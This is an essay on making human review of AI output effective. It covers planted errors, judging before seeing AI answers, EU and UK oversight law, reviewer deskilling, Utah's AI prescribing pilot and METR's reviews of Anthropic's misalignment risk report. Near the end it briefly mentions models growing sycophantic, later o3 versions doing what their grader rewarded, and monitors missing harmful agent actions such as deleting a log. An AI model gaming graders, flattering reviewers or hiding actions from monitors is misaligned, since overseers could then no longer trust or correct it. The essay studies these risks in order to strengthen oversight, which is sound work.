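*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) found no such benefit. In this trial, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of them answered, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. The other half saw the AI's answer first. Participants read in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but in the experiment it was right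 on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, and those who saw its answer first scored 65%. The initial answers of those who judged first had not become significantly less accurate, so these participants must have given up many right answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. This may be because their confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the AI. When questioned afterwards, only six of the 48 participants volunteered that the AI had become less reliable.

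The trial is better evidence that judging first can fail than that it does harm. The 12.5-point difference in the last block comes from 24 people in each group and ten sounds per person, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 27 points. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, though Schlicker and colleagues call them all physicians. The AI failed in an unusual way, going from nearly always right to always wrong within 40 cases. A real system might fail on one type of patient while working well on the rest. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so they can't tell how much of the result came from the mismatch.

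Two other results suggest that the order matters less than whether the AI or the person is more often right. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better. The AI alone scored 87% and clinicians without it 75%, so deferring to the AI was usually right. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

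Judging first also lets the software store reviewers' initial answers so the operator can compare them with the AI's, whatever reviewers do after seeing the AI's answer. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's. They will disagree with the AI on 26% of cases if it is right 90% of the time, 50% if it is right half the time, and 80% if it is always wrong. The operator could detect a failing system from a rise like that even if no reviewer noticed anything.

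A sensible rule is therefore to keep the reviewer's first answer and, if it differs from the AI's, send both to a second person without saying which came from the AI. This protects right answers that the first reviewer might otherwise abandon. It takes as long as doing the task without AI, so it is practical mainly for the random share and for high-stakes cases.

### Evidence that a reviewer can check

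More information about an AI's answer doesn't necessarily help people judge it. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task without the AI.

The display should make checking quick. If an AI-written claim summary gives a repair cost of $4,200, the display should open the invoice at the line with the total, so the reviewer can check the number in seconds. A paragraph on why the cost is reasonable may persuade the reviewer without showing whether the number is right.

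Sources and test results can also give false reassurance. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people treat fluent prose and the mere presence of citations as signs of accuracy, and even experienced developers assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests. Quoting the relevant passage beside each claim is safer than giving only a reference. A test report should state what the tests cover. A line such as "All 12 tests passed; none includes a refund" would have pointed the programmers in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues to the fault that many of them missed.

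If two checkers disagree, the reviewer should see the exact point of disagreement, such as one reading the date of an accident as 5 March and the other as 3 May, so that they can look it up. If they see only that one checker is 80% confident and the other 60%, they have no specific fact to check and may side with the more confident one.

Showing people everything the AI did doesn't solve the problem either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies and found that people overlooked small but important errors when a display listed an agent's steps in detail. The team then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, which helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. An operator who judged the new display by user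 feedback would therefore overrate it.

Reviewers' own reports can still help if reviewers are asked how thoroughly they checked. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers' ratings of their thoroughness were more informative than their ratings of their confidence. The 16 programmers who fixed one hidden fault and missed another rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task they got right. A thoroughness rating is useful only when compared with the same person's usual rating, because some people rate themselves highly on everything.

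Counting clicks and keystrokes would be misleading. On tasks where programmers fixed the fault, they weren't typing for 62% of the time, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They were probably reading and thinking during those pauses.

### Why people miss rare errors

The better an AI system gets, the harder its remaining errors are for people to find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have also found this low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

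In the running example, about 51% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 1.1% of the unflagged ones. These proportions happen to be nearly the same as in Wolfe's images. A reviewer who is alert when checking flagged answers may therefore miss many more errors among the unflagged ones. Reading text differs from searching pictures, so the exact figures may not carry over.

The effect has several causes. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner, and they may demand stronger evidence before they report a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to drifting attention. In earlier studies, the effect persisted when people were forced to wait before answering, and when they were shown the areas they had not yet looked at.

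Planted targets work better. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the security officer spots it, the system immediately tells them it was a test. Officers therefore see threats regularly, even though real ones are almost never present, and the airport learns how many each officer catches. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that some of these images look artificial, which could undermine the method.

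*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested planted targets with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 displays that all contained a T, and the researchers revealed its position afterwards. False alarms remained rare.

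In a second experiment, students searched for both T and O. When all the planted targets were Ts, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. A third experiment, which tracked participants' eyes, found that they looked first at shapes resembling the target researchers had planted more often, but did not examine more of the display overall. If an operator plants only wrong dates, reviewers will probably get better at finding wrong dates but not at finding missing warnings.

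Studies that planted errors in AI output found low catch rates. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. These studies did not test whether planting errors regularly keeps reviewers alert over months, so the evidence for that comes mainly from research on visual search.

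An operator can plant realistic errors in the review queue, drawing them from past audits and complaints. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested an AI reviewer on financial briefs, is a useful model because it planted mistakes a hurried analyst might make, such as a figure from the wrong quarter, another company's figure or two swapped digits. Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted errors, but not which items contain them. The software must remove the planted errors before anything is released or added to a training set.

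A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a team's catch rate. If a team catches 24 of 40, the estimate is 60%, give or take 15 points. That is precise enough to notice a team that misses most errors, but not to rank individual reviewers.

### Giving people and machines different work

People are most useful when they look for errors that AI tends to miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) records who found which errors in three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US. A team of AI agents controlled an X-ray instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next, while one scientist directed them.

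The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text in the logs, but caught 18% of the errors the team corrected in the first and third experiments, and 8% in the second, not counting the scientist's own errors. The agents usually found faults by reading code and logs. The scientist more often noticed that a result made no physical sense, for example when the software reported the orientation of a structure that had left no valid signal in the data.

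In another case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent confirmed the setting, but this showed only what the software was supposed to do. The scientist saw on a plot of the measured positions that they still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent then found the fault in the code.

The agents caught the scientist's mistakes too, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant in making, finding or fixing the error.

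The study covers one scientist at one instrument, and there is no way to tell from its records how many errors went unnoticed. An AI model did most of the labelling, and a person who checked a sample of its reconstructed chains of events confirmed 62% to 86% of them, depending on the experiment and type of chain. The division of work is still plausible, so people could inspect plots and finished results while programs and agents check settings, logs and arithmetic.

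Finding missing information may be another good task for people. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI judges are much worse at noticing what a clinical note leaves out than at checking what it contains. The physicians in the 2025 study missed many omissions, but no more often than they missed other errors. The two results come from different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

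The strongest evidence for letting AI allocate human work comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas in the images.

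*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due.

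| Result for 105,915 women | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the interval-cancer result, 82 cases compared with 93, as a 12% reduction. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse, and it did. The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but the trial can't show how much of it came from the allocation of readers and how much from the marks on the images.

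Every mammogram in MASAI still had a human reader, so a low score removed only the second reading. In a study of past examinations, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers. Some of the other interval cancers were probably not yet visible, but if people had read only the mammograms with the top score, they would have had no chance of finding any that were.

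### A review plan for the 10,000 answers

Most operators can't afford a human reader for every output, but they can follow MASAI in putting second readers where errors are concentrated. The following plan assumes Chohlas-Wood's times and success rates, so a reviewer catches 80% of errors in flagged answers and 50% in unflagged ones. It also assumes that nobody rejects a correct answer.

| Step | Answers | Hours | Real errors caught |
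|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer checks every flagged answer | 780 | 65 | 320 |
| A second reviewer checks the flagged answers that the first one cleared | 460 | 38 | 40 |
| Reviewers judge a random 5% of the unflagged answers, mixed with 40 planted errors, without seeing the AI's verdict | 500 | 83 | 2 or 3 |
| Total | | 187 | about 362 |

The work would take five people one 37.5-hour week. It would leave about 138 errors, lowering the error rate from 5% to about 1.4%. Reviewing all 10,000 answers once would take 1,602 hours and catch about 370 errors, only eight more.

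The second step is worth the time because 80 of the 460 cleared answers, or 17%, are still wrong. These errors are probably harder to spot, so the plan is based on the second reviewer finding only half of them, or 40. Spending the same 38 hours on more unflagged answers would turn up one or two errors.

In the third step, the operator uses the planted errors to judge how far to trust the result. If reviewers find two or three real errors in 460 answers, the apparent error rate is about 0.5%. If they catch only 20 of the 40 planted errors, the operator should roughly double that estimate, to about 1.1%, or raise it further if the planted errors were easier to find than real ones.

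The total depends heavily on how well people review. If the first reviewer caught only 44% of the flagged errors, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, and the second caught a quarter of the rest, the plan would catch about 235 errors and more than half would go out. The operator should therefore put planted errors among the flagged answers too, which would take an extra 5 minutes each.

The few real errors found in the random share can help reviewers find many others. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors that the checker missed come from applying last year's policy terms, and reviewers recognise this from two examples. If a script then finds 600 answers that cite those terms, checking each for this one mistake takes 20 hours at 2 minutes per answer. If reviewers catch 80% of the other 58 errors, they will find about 46, roughly as many as they would find by spending 1,460 hours on all the remaining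 unflagged answers. One batch may not contain two examples of the same mistake, so the operator should keep a list of errors across batches.

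## Giving reviewers the authority, time and skill to change a result

The review plan for the 10,000 answers assumes that a reviewer who finds an error can get it corrected. But the reviewer may have only thirty seconds per answer, lack the document that would reveal the error, or have a manager who treats every rejection as a delay. European and British laws call for "effective" or "meaningful" human involvement in some AI decisions. An operator can test five conditions to find out whether its own review is effective or meaningful.

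### Five conditions and their warning signs

| Condition | Sign that it is missing | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can see the evidence that would reveal an error | Nobody opens the source documents | Show a colleague the review screen with a known error and ask what on it reveals the error |
| The reviewer has time to look | Approvals come faster than anyone could read the text | Compare review times with the length of the texts |
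| The reviewer can judge the work | Planted errors get through | Return the missed errors with more time and all the sources |
| The reviewer may overrule the AI without penalty | Rejecting takes far longer than approving | Time both, and read the reviewers' performance targets |
| The reviewer sometimes does overrule it | Rejections are far rarer than errors | Compare the override rate with the error rate from an audit sample |

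Time is easier to check than authority or skill. Adults read English at roughly 240 words a minute, so someone who approves a 1,200-word report after one minute has not read most of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends watching for review times that shrink while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the work gets more complex. But a reviewer who knows about the timer can leave the page open without reading it. The paper warns that people may game such measures, and that employers may use the data to judge staff.

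When a reviewer misses a planted error, the cause may be poor working conditions rather than a lack of skill. The operator should change those conditions if the reviewer finds the error after getting more time and the source documents, and otherwise provide training or a different reviewer.

Whether an override rate near zero is a bad sign depends on what people review. In the running example, 51% of flagged answers are wrong, so a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors should reject about 41% of the flagged answers. One who rejects 5% is almost certainly approving out of habit. Only 1.1% of unflagged answers are wrong, so a reviewer who catches half of those errors still has about a one in five chance of rejecting nothing in 300 answers.

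A high override rate isn't proof of good review either, because people also overrule correct answers. A second person should judge a sample of overrides without knowing which answer came from the AI.

Workflows often penalize reviewers for overruling the AI. Suppose reviewers have a target of 12 flagged answers an hour, approving takes one click, and every rejection requires a form that takes ten minutes. Rejecting five of the 12 adds 50 minutes, so the hour's quota takes 110 minutes. Rejections can fall as a result, even if no manager forbids them.

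A reviewer's override also has to change what the company releases or trains on. If a script has already copied a batch of generated documents into the training set, a later rejection changes only the review log. The operator can check for this by searching for 20 recently rejected items in the released material or training data.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system and to interpret and override its output. The Act also names automation bias and requires that systems be supplied to users in a form that enables overseers to "remain aware" of it.

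Awareness is a modest goal, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the silent faults even after being warned about the tests. Article 26 of the Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum review time or catch rate, so an organisation could follow the wording closely even if its reviewers find very little.

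A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. As with two AI checkers, the second person adds much less protection if both tend to make the same mistakes, which is plausible when both look at the same photograph of someone who resembles the suspect. The EU or a member state can also waive the requirement by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the main uses of the technology, where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

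None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

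Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if it was made with "no meaningful human involvement". If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, as refusing a loan might, the person affected has a right to obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the decision. The provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) in the Data Protection Act now apply the same test to law enforcement, and have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

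A lender therefore can't avoid these duties just by having a token reviewer sign off on decisions. But it has a reason to try, because the rules for automated decisions don't apply to those with meaningful human involvement. The Act does little to define meaningful involvement. It requires anyone judging it to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and leaves the rest to guidance and the courts.

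The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance titled *Automated decision-making, including profiling* in March 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that, under the draft, reviewers should have the training to understand the system's logic, output, limitations and risks. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because designers finish their work before there is a decision to influence. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI recruitment* adds that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

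These criteria are close to the conditions in the table, especially on skill and authority. But a highly trained reviewer with full authority may still have only thirty seconds per case. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, comes closer to addressing this problem by saying that review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expects the final guidance in 2026 and a statutory code of practice after that.

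### Whether oversight rules can do harm

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks such rules can make matters worse. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies and finds that they assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Research mostly suggests that they can't, because people often defer to bad advice and often make decisions less accurate when they override an algorithm.

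If that is right, a human reviewer can help a faulty system win approval. An agency that would never let software alone decide who gets a benefit may accept the same software once a person reviews its decisions, even if that person changes almost none of them. The reviewer also becomes convenient to blame. Green gives the example of Detroit, where facial recognition contributed to a wrongful arrest and the police blamed the investigators for relying on it. The investigators made a serious mistake, but blaming them draws attention away from the people who bought the software and decided how detectives would use it.

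Green proposes that an agency must first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to examine that case before the agency goes ahead. Green doesn't conclude that people should leave these decisions to machines.

Testing reviewers on known errors is also the best reply to the objection, because it can show whether oversight works. A benefits office could give its caseworkers 100 past claims in which the AI's recommendation is known to be wrong, mixed with several hundred in which it is right. If they catch 70 of the errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 60% and 78%. If they catch 15, the office should not describe them as a safeguard. The office should also report how often they reject correct recommendations, because otherwise they could pass by rejecting everything.

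The objection still applies to laws that require only a qualified reviewer. It also partly applies to a single test before launch, since caseworkers who know they are in a trial are probably more careful than they will be a year later. The office would have to repeat the test during ordinary work and say in advance who must suspend the system if the catch rate falls too low. That should be the manager who controls the reviewers' time, which also makes it harder to put all the blame on the reviewers.

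### Whether reviewers lose the skill to judge

A reviewer who passes the test this year may fail it later because supervising AI can weaken their skills. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise AI agents do less of the underlying work, so they get less practice at weighing evidence and spotting anything odd. Newcomers may never acquire these skills. Bainbridge described this irony in earlier automation, and it also applies to software that carries out dozens of steps and then asks for approval.

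The most direct evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software for marking possible growths on the screen. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in examinations done without the software. They compared the three months before the centres introduced it with the three months after.

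Before they started using the software, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they had started using it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when they worked without it. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

Loss of skill is only one of the remaining explanations, because the study compared two periods and other things changed between them. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with the software, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The patients differed too, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which suggests that something besides the lack of software was lowering the detection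 rate. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but got used to waiting for the software to point things out.

Whether a clinician has stopped looking or lost the skill makes no difference to a patient examined without the software. It matters a great deal to an employer, because someone who has only stopped looking may recover quickly after a reminder or after missing a few planted errors, while someone who has lost the skill needs retraining.

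The evidence for office work is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity, but this doesn't show whether they became worse at finding errors. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks permission to act, so its user must follow a plan as the agent carries it out. This is a good reason to expect more difficulty, but it doesn't show that the difficulty will last.

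Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired reviewers could damage the model itself. Developers often train models on people's approvals. If worn-out reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the next model learns to write that way, which makes careful review even harder. The paper presents this as a risk and reports no experiment showing the whole cycle, but each step has some support. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, repeated preference training increased traits such as sycophancy, and the later versions of o3 increasingly did what their grader rewarded.

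They propose remedies such as regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, enforced breaks and planted errors. They also want employers to drop targets that reward volume and to ensure that reviewers don't benefit when an output passes. They leave testing these measures with AI agents to later research. Planted targets have helped people in visual search, and asking people for a judgement before showing them the AI's answer has had mixed results. Neither line of research shows that reviewers stay competent over years of AI use.

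Regular work without AI, the obvious remedy for lost practice, may not be enough to preserve reviewers' skill. In the colonoscopy study, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without the software after it arrived, which is far more unassisted work than most employers would pay for. Their results fell, and if AI caused the fall, practice alone didn't prevent it.

Unassisted work is still useful because it lets an operator measure reviewers' skill. In the plan for the 10,000 answers, reviewers already judge a random 5% of the unflagged answers without seeing the AI's verdict, and the operator can use the planted errors in that share to check whether their catch rate is falling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, the operator needs about 290 planted errors before the change and 290 after it, which will take many batches at 40 per batch.

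### How Utah's prescribing pilot withdraws review

Operators often plan to review everything at first and less later, once the AI has proved reliable. Utah's pilot of an app from Nolla Health, which began in October 2026, is a useful example because its stages are public. The app examines photographs and a questionnaire from adults with mild or moderate acne, and can issue a first prescription without a doctor's visit. It chooses only from approved skin treatments.

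*Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) gives the company's description of how physicians review the app's prescriptions. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

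ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) differs on some details, reporting one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The sources also differ on whether the second stage ends at the 500th patient or covers another 500.

The table shows the highest error rate that would still be plausible after each stage, at 95% confidence. It uses the 3/*n* rule where reviewers find no errors. For the third stage, it assumes 1,000 prescriptions a month, of which physicians review 100.

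| Stage | If physicians object to none | If physicians object to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients, reviewed beforehand | 3% | 10% |
| Next 400 to 500, reviewed afterwards | 0.6% to 0.75% | 7% |
| One month's sample of 100 | 3% | 10% |

The first stage can therefore expose an app that often chooses badly, but it can't show that the app is nearly always right. If physicians would reject 7% of an app's prescriptions, it would still have a 29% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 cases. The company says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its app's recommendations so far. An app with a true agreement rate of exactly 96% would miss the 95% target on 100 cases about one time in five.

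These figures also assume that the physicians catch every error. They approve prescriptions that the AI has already written, so its choice may influence them, as the AI's estimates influenced the pathologists. A stricter test would have one of the two physicians choose a treatment from the photographs and questionnaire before seeing the AI's prescription. Neither physician can find an error that the photographs don't reveal.

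The second stage gives a much better estimate of the error rate but protects patients less. If physicians object to 5% of 500 prescriptions, 25 patients will have received a treatment that a physician would have refused, and some may use it for days before anyone intervenes. Review at this stage is an audit, and by the standard that Chambers describes for the UK, it doesn't count as involvement in the decision because it comes after the decision has taken effect.

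Requiring no serious adverse events among a few hundred patients can't show much about rare harm. If one patient in 1,000 has a serious reaction, there is a 61% chance of seeing none among 500. The first two stages can be as short as four and eight weeks, so slow side effects may also appear too late.

In the third stage, the app could get worse without anyone noticing for a while. If an update made 2% of prescriptions wrong, that would be 20 of the 1,000 written in a month, and the sample would have about a one in eight chance of missing them all. If the fault affected only five patients a month, perhaps those with one uncommon skin condition, that chance would rise to 59%. Reviewing side effects helps with faults that patients notice, but someone whose cream does nothing may cancel the subscription and never report it. Splitting the monthly sample into weekly ones would find common faults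 sooner but would be no better at finding rare ones.

It would be sensible for the operator to return to full review for a few hundred cases after every major update, because the earlier results came from the previous version of the system. The operator should also review extra cases from small patient groups.

Who does the reviewing matters too. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company, Nolla, sends the state monthly reports on matters such as patient numbers and outcomes. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. This overlap doesn't mean the reviews are dishonest, but it is the kind that Mitchell and colleagues advise against.

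Utah had already faced this problem in a pilot with another company, Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says that physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which could rule out an error rate above 1.2% in that class. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In the first five months of results, the AI generally agreed with physicians. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the company's own physicians supplied the data. The state has since begun an independent review.

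Utah's gradual approach is defensible for acne creams, since the treatments are limited and most mistakes are probably minor and reversible. Its 100 and 500 cases would be far too few for a drug that can kill one patient in 1,000.

### Why outside reviewers need the raw cases

An independent reviewer who sees only a company's report has to trust the company's choice of evidence. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

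They had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A summary can give correct numbers and still omit such details. If a monitor misses five harmful actions in 100, a reviewer has to read those five to learn whether they were borderline cases or included an agent openly deleting a log, which matters a great deal.

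Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal report, so they saw only the examples Anthropic put in it. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed any passage. METR states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the publication process changed none of its conclusions.

METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. This time the reviewers received extensive non-public data as well as a private version of the report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different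 risks, so comparing them can't show how much the extra access changed the verdict.

A smaller operator can offer an outside reviewer similar terms at little cost. The reviewer should draw cases at random from the complete log, including outputs that passed every check, and should be free to report any case the operator refuses to show.
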